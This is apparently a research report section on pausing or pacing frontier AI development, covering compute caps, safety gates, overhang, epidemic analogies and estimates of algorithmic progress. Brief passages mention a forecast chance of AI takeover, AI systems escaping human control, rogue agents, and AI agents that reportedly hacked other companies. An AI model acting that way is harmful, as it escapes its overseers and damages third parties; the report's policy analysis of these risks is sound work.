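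In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favor combining a cap on compute with a waiting period. They say the cap slows progress as soon as it takes effect, while the waiting period matters more in the long run. If governments will accept only one, they think the two are close enough in value that people should push for whichever is more feasible.

### Safety gates and the problem of choosing a speed

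A safety gate could in principle put the delay where it does the most good, because developers would have to slow down only when they couldn't show that continuing was safe. The AI Futures Project considers a version of this the best design in the long run. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. In the group's illustration, getting from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that AI takes over. The gate reduces that chance to about 40 percent. The group admits that a monthly limit of 1 percent is enormously high by aviation standards.

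Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous models. Westover also thinks a gate may stop developers too late, like a driver who brakes only near the edge of a cliff and finds the brakes weaker than expected. The pause at 1.0 in the table of restraints has the same weakness, because it gives very good results unless danger begins sooner than people thought.

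A limit on the pace of AI development needs a measure of that pace, and developers can game any measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is usually lower in more capable models. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better able to understand and monitor AI. In reply, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so could stay within the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would accept such limits as one part of a larger scheme.

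People who want to slow AI also disagree about the right speed. Dean W. Ball, who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, envisions a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's", according to *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Others would like as much progress as AI made in 2025 to take five to ten years. Since AI is advancing faster in 2026 than in 2025, these speeds differ by more than a factor of five.

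Since nobody can calculate the right speed, Calero would start with a rough limit and change it as evidence comes in. That requires an authority that can act quickly, so he suggests automatic triggers, or a schedule that applies unless officials decide otherwise.

### Overhang under a slower pace

Slower progress also builds an overhang. At half speed, developers fall behind the unrestrained path half as fast as they would during a pause, but the restraint must last twice as long to produce the same delay. That is why every restraint in the earlier table led to an equally strong rebound.

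If chips keep accumulating during a long pause in software progress, a later intelligence explosion could be much faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, which would halt improvements in AI software from about 2030 while the stock of chips kept growing. Total compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast and take about two weeks instead of a year. In 2040 it could take less than a day. The AI Futures Project anticipated this danger, and its plan includes a threat to destroy the chips if the deal breaks down.

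Calero thinks an overhang is a problem even while the restraint holds. As chips and algorithms improve, reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it and each has more to gain from cheating. Eventually a government must either let capability rise faster or restrict chip production and research on algorithms, which would be very costly. A gradually rising cap reduces the problem because developers can use some of the improvements as they arrive. A tax has a similar effect because companies will pay more as AI becomes more valuable, though the tax then slows them less. Calero also expects a restraint of several years to reduce demand for chips and so slow their improvement, but he is not confident about this.

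### The case for a full stop

Some supporters of a pause think that most arguments for slowing down apply equally to stopping. Choosing the right speed is as hard as choosing the right date, and knowing when further progress is safe is no easier than knowing when a pause can end. If researchers turn out to need stronger models, governments can end the pause and let capability rise slowly. A stop is also simpler to write into law and enforce, because any frontier training is a violation, whereas a cap requires inspectors to work out what every job was for.

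The argument about enforcement seems the strongest of these. The AI Futures Project lists a temporary pause as its first option partly because the US government could order one with almost no preparation. The project would use the pause until better measures were ready, so one could combine the two approaches by stopping first and then pacing. The argument about choosing a speed is weaker, because choosing the wrong speed loses some of the benefit, while a badly placed pause was worse than doing nothing in the table of restraints.

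Others want to pause only once AI reaches about human level. They think AI isn't catastrophically dangerous before then, and that human-level AI would greatly help safety research. Opponents argue that a pause would be much harder to achieve at that point, because human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would fight hard to continue. It would probably also speed up capability research more than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. Secret work would be harder to catch if one person with a good model could replace a whole team of researchers. On the other hand, mass unemployment might make voters demand a pause they would not support today.

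These difficulties apply to any plan that waits until the critical window to slow down, including Calero's. A government that intends to slow down later may change its mind, or may still be debating whether AI has entered the window after AI has already left it. Everyone at the AI Futures Project is confident that strong pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. In August 2026 they disagreed about whether to begin immediately, but all of them wanted a moderate trial so that institutions could learn how to do it. Starting early uses up some of a country's lead over its rivals, although Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has a large enough lead to do so, with about nine times China's AI compute.

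Calero names several conditions under which a pause would be right after all. Harm might appear suddenly at some level of capability, without warning signs. Preparation might be almost as useful far from the danger as close to it. Or people might need so much time inside the window that even very slow progress would take them through it too soon. Lifland's position is close to this last case, because he thinks researchers need many more years, not one or two, before they can be confident of aligning superintelligent AI.

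## Whether anything in AI is used up as susceptible people are

In the SIR model, an epidemic ends even without a vaccine, because infections use up the people who can still catch the disease. If AI development also used up something it needs, the danger might pass by itself, and a slowdown would only have to keep it manageable until then. The table compares the main terms of the SIR model with their nearest counterparts in AI.

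| In the SIR model | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious people | Capability of the best models | Infectious people recover, but capability does not fall |
| Susceptible people | Improvements that developers have not yet made | Nobody knows how many there are, and one improvement can make others possible |
| Rate of transmission (β) | Speed at which developers turn chips, money and ideas into capability | Transmission returns to its old rate after distancing, but progress may be faster after a pause |
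| Recovery with immunity | None | Companies retire old models, but only to replace them with stronger ones |
| R0 | Further progress that each step of progress makes possible | Spread of the disease lowers the number that each case infects, but AI progress may make further progress easier |
| Distancing | A pause or pacing | Distancing acts on the only cause of growth, but chips and algorithms can improve during a pause |
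| Hospital capacity | Protection | Hospitals have to cope until the wave passes, but protection has to last |

### Capability accumulates

People with an infection stop passing it on after some days. A trained model, however, consists of numbers called weights, which a company can copy and run for as long as it has suitable chips. The code and know-how behind the model also remain, and researchers use them to build the next one.

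AI capability is more like the share of people who have ever caught the disease, because neither falls. New infections per day then correspond to the speed of AI progress, which could well peak. But new infections decline because few susceptible people remain, and AI progress would need some other reason to slow down.

Dangerous capabilities also become cheaper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that once a developer has reached some level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls steeply. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

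Estimates of how fast the cost of AI is falling vary widely. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), conservatively assumes that the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* gives a fortyfold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of intelligence. As an epidemic spreads, the virus has fewer people left to infect, whereas a given AI capability becomes available to more people every year.

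The reason infections rebound after distancing therefore can't explain a jump in AI capability after a pause. Infections return after early distancing because nearly everyone is still susceptible, but they grow no faster than before. If AI capability resumed growing in the same way after a pause, the catch-up fraction would be 0. Faster growth requires an overhang of unused chips, money or algorithms, which has no counterpart in the standard SIR model.

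AI risk also doesn't end naturally the way an epidemic does. If some level of capability brought a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year (an invented figure) and nobody improved protection, the chance would add up to 18 percent over ten years and about half over 35. Holding capability at that level would stop the yearly risk from growing, but only better protection would reduce it.

### Ideas that become harder to find

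If anything in AI is used up as susceptible people are in an epidemic, it is most plausibly the supply of easy ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) finds that, across several industries, keeping up the same rate of progress takes more and more research effort. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

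*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples from AI. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. They can't make the same discoveries again, so the next gains take more work.

Economists describe this with the semi-endogenous growth law. "Endogenous" means that progress comes from research within the economy, and "semi" that research can keep up a steady rate of growth only if research effort itself keeps growing. Tadepalli applies the law to AI:

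dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−b)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. The exponent b is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. (Tadepalli writes it as β, which this report uses for the transmission of a disease.) When the level of technology doubles, the same research effort makes it grow at 1/2^b of its previous percentage rate.

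If b and λ are both 1, for example, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to A every year. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two, the third takes four and the tenth takes 512. So the law sets no cap on capability, but with a fixed number of researchers, progress could become so slow that a cap would make little difference.

The number of researchers is unlikely to stay fixed once AI systems do research themselves. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a small example in which a fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI has become efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If every further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If every further doubling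 takes only one and a half times as many papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers per doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

An epidemic grows when each case causes more than one new infection, and AI progress has a similar threshold. Infections push that number below 1 by using up susceptible people, but nothing guarantees that AI research will slow itself in the same way. Eth and Davidson use the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate of a similar number, for the efficiency of AI software, is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. It is therefore unclear whether the depletion of easy improvements or the feedback from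 better AI is stronger.

Genewein and colleagues think the increasing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle once AI systems are useful researchers. Training 18 times as many people takes years, but they think a company could probably run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking chips from other work. The copies would still have to wait for experimental results.

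Easy ideas are used up by research, not by the passage of time. If research on algorithms stops during a pause, the easy ideas are still there afterwards, just as most people are still susceptible after strict distancing. If the research continues, it uses up easy ideas, but developers can apply each resulting improvement to the next training run, so the depletion adds to the overhang. In an epidemic, by contrast, infections during distancing make the later wave smaller.

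### Limits on data, money and power

Models learn from text that people have written, and developers' demand for new text is growing faster than people can write it. But training on a text doesn't use it up, so the next model can learn from it too. Genewein and colleagues think that simulations and AI-generated material could replace much of the missing text, and that the shortage could slow progress but not necessarily stop it. They are also unsure whether limits on money and energy would stop it, because the income from AI may pay for further growth.

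The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated how much such limits slow growth in computing power. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a new plant for the most advanced chips takes four or five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware. At its previous rate of growth, it would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until about 2035. It said the slowdown could be smaller, since companies sometimes build much faster than usual.

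These limits restrict how fast developers can add computing power, and a halt in frontier training could loosen them. If companies kept building power plants and data centres during the halt, some of the new capacity would be ready by the time training resumed. The shortage would be worse only if the halt also stopped construction or scared off investors.

Physical limits would eventually cap capability, but they appear far away. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 powers of ten. Better chips could add about 6, because today's perform around 10^13 calculations per joule and the limit for conventional computing is around 3 × 10^19. Building more chips, powered by the solar energy that reaches the Earth, could add another 5.

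That makes 23 powers of ten. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute now grows by about one power of ten a year, and at that rate AI would reach the limits in about 23 years. The software estimate is the weakest of the three because it rests on a guess about how much better a learning system could be than a human brain. Forethought also notes that progress could slow long before these limits, for example because of diminishing returns or regulation.

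Capability would not fall after reaching such a ceiling, but protection would then have a fixed level to reach. In the three invented routes from 0 to 100, the risk gap closed in this way some years after capability stopped rising. A ceiling so far above today's systems, though, is little help to anyone planning a pause of one or two years.

### Whether exposure builds resistance

What people learn from living with AI may be a closer counterpart to immunity. Bostrom worries that a pause would deprive the world of this experience. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly argues for releasing models in small steps, so that the company can learn from each one and society has time to adjust. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI (2024)* observes that societies usually adapt to new technologies over time.

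Events in 2026 support the idea that people learn something from experience. In April, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. Axios reported that the news jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. After OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies in July, Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden".

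The best plan in the SIR model also relies on exposure, since the government lets some people catch the disease to lower the later peak. But immunity in the model is automatic and complete, whereas people have to work to learn from AI, and the lessons may not apply to the next system. For example, safety training based on conversations failed when models began to act on their own.

In other ways, exposure to AI offers a better balance of protection to harm than infection does. In the SIR model, an infection is itself the harm the planner wants to limit, while an incident with a weak AI system may be much less serious than the one it helps people prevent. Such an incident is more like a vaccine made from a weakened virus. A company that has an incident can also protect others by telling them what went wrong.

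Security flaws are perhaps the closest thing in AI to susceptible people. Once programmers repair a flaw and users install the repair, attackers can no longer use it. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. But new code introduces new flaws, and stronger models find old ones that weaker models missed. A pause would let defenders work through the flaws that current models can find, without a new model adding to the list.

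This fits the main reply to the exposure argument, which is that people can keep using existing models during a pause in training, noticing their faults and changing laws and working habits. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that models have improved faster than people have found uses for them, and that slower improvement would narrow the gap. He calls this gap a "capability overhang", but it is different from the overhang that a pause might create. Thompson opposes the campaign for pacing and suspects that it serves the companies' commercial interests, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate this benefit.

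*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* defends, similarly argues that companies have to build products and reorganise work before a new capability has much effect on the economy. If society is still years behind in adapting to the models it already has, it would lose little useful experience during a one-year halt in training.

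Delaying a model's release keeps the public from gaining experience with it. A pause in training could have a similar effect if the first new model afterwards is far stronger than the last. The exposure argument is strong only if such a jump occurs, so it depends on the overhang and adds little to the case against a pause that ends gradually.

Pachocki of OpenAI gives a different reason to keep training. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he says people will need powerful and well-aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue AI agents. He considers this the strongest argument for building much smarter models quickly, but warns against using it to excuse recklessness. Existing models would help less with this, since they may be too weak to defend against stronger AI that someone else builds during the pause.

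Toner calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its spread to ordinary users an "adaptation buffer". She suggests governments could use it to help power companies improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. A halt in frontier training would not lengthen the buffer for capabilities that already exist, because other developers could still copy them at falling cost. It would postpone new capabilities, and Toner is pessimistic about a world facing several new threats within a few years.

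She is also much less hopeful that adaptation will work against AI systems that escape human control. People have long dealt with criminals who have better tools, but never with machines more capable than themselves. Exposure to weak systems protects people least when the danger comes from an ability those systems lack.

### What a pause can use up

A pause may use up things that make restraint possible, such as the most advanced developer's lead. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for that developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, so the pause would have to be short unless the competitor agreed to stop too. Concern about competitors also applies between countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of an American pause, "You can't, because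 the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

Political support for slowing AI may also be used up. Bostrom worries that people might conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one when it would help. Unheeded warnings could have the same effect if no catastrophe follows. The 2023 call for a six-month halt doesn't seem to have had that effect, since support for slowing AI was much broader in 2026. But no pause took place, so nobody has yet seen how people would react to one that required sacrifices from them and had no visible result.

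Support can also grow. According to Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord expects gradual progress to make the dangers of AI visible, which would make an international agreement easier. A pause that began before people had seen those dangers would have to rely on the support that already existed.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans became less cautious while many of them could still catch the virus. Patience with an AI pause could likewise run out before protection was ready. Bostrom describes the opposite danger, that a government might keep putting off the end of a pause. Ord prefers a moratorium that continues until society decides to end it over a pause that ends automatically. Such a moratorium would prevent an unplanned restart, but it would require public support for as long as it lasted.

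## How much lost progress returns after a slowdown, in models of AI development

The earlier examples of a one-year pause assumed that developers would soon regain 80 percent of the progress they lost. Nobody has measured this catch-up fraction, because the whole AI industry has never paused. But researchers have estimated how fast chips, spending and algorithms improve, and have modelled how a shortage of computing power affects algorithmic progress. Anything that keeps improving during a pause adds to the overhang, while a halt in improvement can cause a lasting delay.

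### How fast each input grows

The compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Chip supply grows more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in total AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year.

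Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips because the leading companies are buying a larger share of the chips and running each training job for longer. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI thinks that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects companies to reach that limit around 2027.

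Higher spending contributes much more to the growth of training runs than better chips do. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites a figure of about 1.3 times a year for growth in the computation that a dollar buys. After a one-year pause, the next training run could be about 1.3 times as large as the last if companies had held their budgets steady, or five times as large if they had kept raising them as before.

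Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. Researchers usually compare models from different years that get similar test scores, and work out how much less training compute the newer ones needed. Epoch AI's review of such estimates found uncertainty ranges running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The reviewer's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the compute needed to match a capability some model has already reached might fall 60-fold a year. If so, a capability that now takes 60 times more compute than a cap allows would fit under the cap a year later.

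Several well-known estimates put algorithmic progress at close to threefold a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, two of them concern the cost of training and a third concerns the cost of running a finished model, so the similar figures don't all confirm the same rate.

| Input | Growth in a year | In powers of ten | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 0.1 | Chip prices and speeds |
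| AI chips in use | 2.6-fold | 0.4 | Estimates from chip sales |
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5-fold | 0.7 | Estimates for individual models |
| Algorithms | 3- to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 | Inference from test scores |

(Growth in chips and in computation per dollar is already part of the growth in training compute, so only the last two rows add up.)

### Slower compute growth and slower algorithms

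Progress in algorithms may itself depend on a growing supply of compute, because researchers have to test their ideas on real models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure an AI agent's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

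In the model, time horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve according to the semi-endogenous growth law, with the compute for experiments (X) as the research effort. Since ideas become harder to find, algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if X keeps growing. In the long run,

growth rate of A = (λ/b) × growth rate of X

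As before, λ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort, and b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If a company keeps the same split of compute between training and experiments, halving the growth of its compute halves the growth of both A and C, and therefore of the time horizon.

A complete freeze in compute would slow algorithmic progress gradually. Suppose b is 1 and algorithms normally triple in efficiency each year. In a year with no growth in experiments, they would still become 2.1 times as efficient, and by the end they would be improving at about half their usual rate.

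Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training compute and time horizon on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes, trained by nearly the same methods but with different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation among 30 data points, after allowing each combination of family and test its own starting level.

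The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which gave the larger models less text relative to their size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the figure rose to 95 percent. They consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two model families and some evidence suggests the flattening is real.

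The test also can't show whether running fewer experiments would slow algorithmic progress, because the models within each family used the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it would, and this assumption is the part of the theory that matters most for a pause.

They also used the slope to estimate algorithmic progress. They divided the past growth in time horizon by the slope to get the total growth in effective compute, then subtracted the growth in training compute. The estimate for algorithms is about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

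The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after growth has slowed. If the flattening in the test is real, all these delays are longer, and AI that can complete week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

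These delays come from a lasting slowdown in compute, so they don't show how much progress would return after a temporary one. The model also rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because it counts only compute as research effort. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. They did not model AI systems that do research, and such systems matter far more now if Amodei is right about what has happened since the summer of 2026.

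### Whether algorithms improve without large experiments

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated how much computation it took to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements adopted by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, or with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run.

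Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute the inventions took, but researchers with less compute would presumably have used it more carefully. Among inventions that needed significant compute, the amount required has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical invention of 2028 will need around a thousand H100s, so a cap could slow algorithmic progress more in future than it would have in the past.

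Counting inventions gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how much each improvement contributes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed recent improvements from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and trained it again. Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain in compute efficiency.

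They then compared Transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, an older type of network that Transformers replaced from 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. If the trend held up to the amount of compute that notable models typically used in 2023, which is well below what the largest used, the advantage would be about 350-fold. On that estimate, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023, measured in powers of ten. A developer with little compute would have gained only about 20-fold over the same period, compared with more than 3,000-fold for the developer of a typical notable model.

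Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. But their largest network had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's reviewer notes that they extrapolated their results by about five orders of magnitude. The reviewer also thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, which may depend less on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers many existing AI models, but its data were too thin to test whether algorithmic progress depends on scale, and its estimates assume that it doesn't.

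If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a cap on compute could hide some of the progress made under it. According to Barnett, the Transformer's inventors trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight chips. Researchers could invent something similar during a pause, but most of its benefit would appear only when developers used it in a large training run afterwards. The overhang would then be larger than anyone could tell from small models.

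They might also fail to recognise such an invention, since it may look unremarkable at small scale. The opposite mistake is common too. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." After a pause without large experiments, developers would still need time to find out which of their many promising ideas worked.

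### A tenfold cut in research compute

A 2026 extension of the AI Futures Project's model of AI development covers a much harsher restraint, in which a company suddenly loses 90 percent of its research compute, with equal cuts to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. Its progress becomes about six times slower (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8) than that of a company whose compute stays frozen at the old level. The slowdown would be larger compared with a company whose compute keeps growing.

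Let E be the effective compute that has gone into the company's models so far, C the training computation it carries out per year, and A the efficiency of its algorithms. Then

dE/dt = C × A

speed of progress = C × A / E

On the day of the cut, C falls tenfold while A and E stay the same, so speed also falls tenfold. The company's algorithms then keep improving while E grows only slowly, so A/E rises and speed recovers until effective compute grows as fast as the algorithms improve. For example, suppose speed was one power of ten a year before the cut, and algorithms improve by 0.3 powers of ten a year afterwards. Speed drops to 0.1, climbs to 0.15 after one year and 0.24 after three, and approaches 0.3.

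The recovery is only partial because the company also has less compute for experiments. Suppose that progress settles at N times slower than before. At any given level of capability, the company now has a tenth of the training compute, so its algorithms must be 10/N times better than they would otherwise have been at that level. Better algorithms are harder to improve, which slows research by a factor of (10/N)^b, and smaller experiments slow it by a further 10^λ. Together these two factors must equal N, which gives

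N = 10^((λ + b)/(1 + b))

If λ is 0.5 and b is 1 (both invented values), N is 5.6. If ideas became only slightly harder to find (b close to 0), N would be about 3. If they became harder to find very quickly, N would approach the full factor of 10.

The result depends heavily on whether a model treats training compute as a stock or a flow. Many models treat it as a stock, and multiply all the training computation ever done by the efficiency of today's algorithms. This method doesn't handle a sudden cut in compute well. If the modeller cuts the stock tenfold, capability drops immediately, even though the company still has its best model. If the modeller keeps the stock and only stops adding to it, each new algorithm also improves training runs that finished years ago, and progress slows by at most about half. The sixfold figure comes from treating training compute as a flow, so that a new algorithm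 makes only later computation more valuable.

Even the flow version may understate the slowdown, because it treats AI development as one continuous training run. Developers sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve today. Another important input, the effect of experimental compute on research, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The sixfold slowdown is therefore calculated from people's judgements, and nobody has observed a tenfold cut in compute.

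The same method gives a rough catch-up fraction for a one-year halt to all training. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, and chips, budgets and algorithms improve as usual during the halt. Without the halt, effective compute would rise from 1 to 10 in that year and reach 31.6 six months later. With the halt, developers lose the 9 units they would have added during the year, so six months after it ends they have 22.6. They are then 0.15 powers of ten behind where they would have been without the halt, compared with a full power of ten when it ended, so they have regained 85 percent of the lost progress.

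This catch-up fraction is close to the 80 percent in the earlier examples. When compute grows this fast, the missing year's compute soon becomes a small part of the total. But the calculation assumes that algorithms improve at full speed without new models, and the catch-up fraction would be lower if they improved more slowly.

### What a cap on training runs leaves untouched

Calero's argument for restricting all research compute relies on an estimate that final training runs use only about a tenth of it. The estimate is based on OpenAI's 2024 spending of about $5 billion on research compute, roughly $500 million of which went to the final runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked the estimate against two smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public.

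| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on a rough estimate for one family of video models, and without it the share is about 12 percent. So Calero's figure holds up fairly well, though it is a share of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of computation is probably higher. The data are also from 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before.

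Most of the research compute not used for final runs goes to experiments, training data that AI models generate, and models that the company never releases. A ban on final runs alone would let this work continue and free some chips for it. If a company moved a tenth of its research compute from final runs to its other research, the compute for that other research would grow by about 11 percent. The company could also improve its existing models' results by letting them reason for longer before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though such models cost more to run.

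Calero accepts that a cap on the size of training runs might still slow algorithmic progress somewhat. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, he notes that training models to reason would not have worked on a model as small as GPT-2, however much compute researchers had for experiments. The effect therefore depends on how low the cap is. A cap at the size of today's largest runs would still let researchers test most ideas at a realistic scale, but one far below that would block many experiments.

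### The overhang left by three restraints

The illustration below uses the growth law in Whitfill and colleagues' model to compare a cap on final training runs, a cap on all research compute, and a halt to chip production. It assumes that training compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, together about 1.2 powers of ten, and that b is 1. Each restraint holds compute at its present level for one year and then ends suddenly, and companies can immediately use any chips they have stored up.

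| Restraint for one year | Progress during the year | Behind the old path at the end | Behind it six months later | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on final training runs | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0 | None |
| Cap on all research compute | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.08 | None |
| No new chips | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 12 months |

(All figures except the delay are in powers of ten of effective compute.)

Under the cap on training runs, experiments continue and algorithms improve at their usual rate. When the cap ends, the companies already have the chips for a run five times as large, so they return immediately to their earlier trajectory of progress.

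The cap on all research compute slows progress more while it lasts, but the rebound is just as strong. Data centres keep filling with chips, which serve customers during the cap and can be used for research when it ends. Algorithms have fallen behind by then, but the easy improvements have yet to be found, and researchers again have all the compute they would have had without the cap. In the six months after the cap, capability rises at about 2.7 powers of ten a year, more than twice the normal speed. Larsen and Dean's plan to shift compute towards customers would leave a similar overhang if it ended suddenly.

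A halt to chip production, by contrast, leaves no stockpile of chips to use afterwards. Production resumes where it stopped and stays a year behind. Experiments stay a year behind too, so algorithms fall further back until the whole industry follows its old path twelve months late. In Stein-Perlman's terms, the two caps fit the return model and the chip halt fits the resumption model.

The contrast is sharper than it would be in reality. Sales figures and company disclosures reasonably support the growth rates for chips and training compute, and the threefold rate for algorithms is inferred from test scores. But the quick recovery of algorithms after a cap on research depends on two assumptions: the value of b and the claim that compute alone drives algorithmic research. If researchers also need time to run experiments in sequence and learn from each, some of the lost year will not come back.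 However, if AI systems do most of the research, the chips that had been serving customers could run automated researchers instead, and the rebound could be faster than in the table.

In the table, better algorithms raise capability at the normal rate while training runs are capped. If most new methods help only in larger runs, capability will rise less during the cap than the table shows and jump further when the cap ends.

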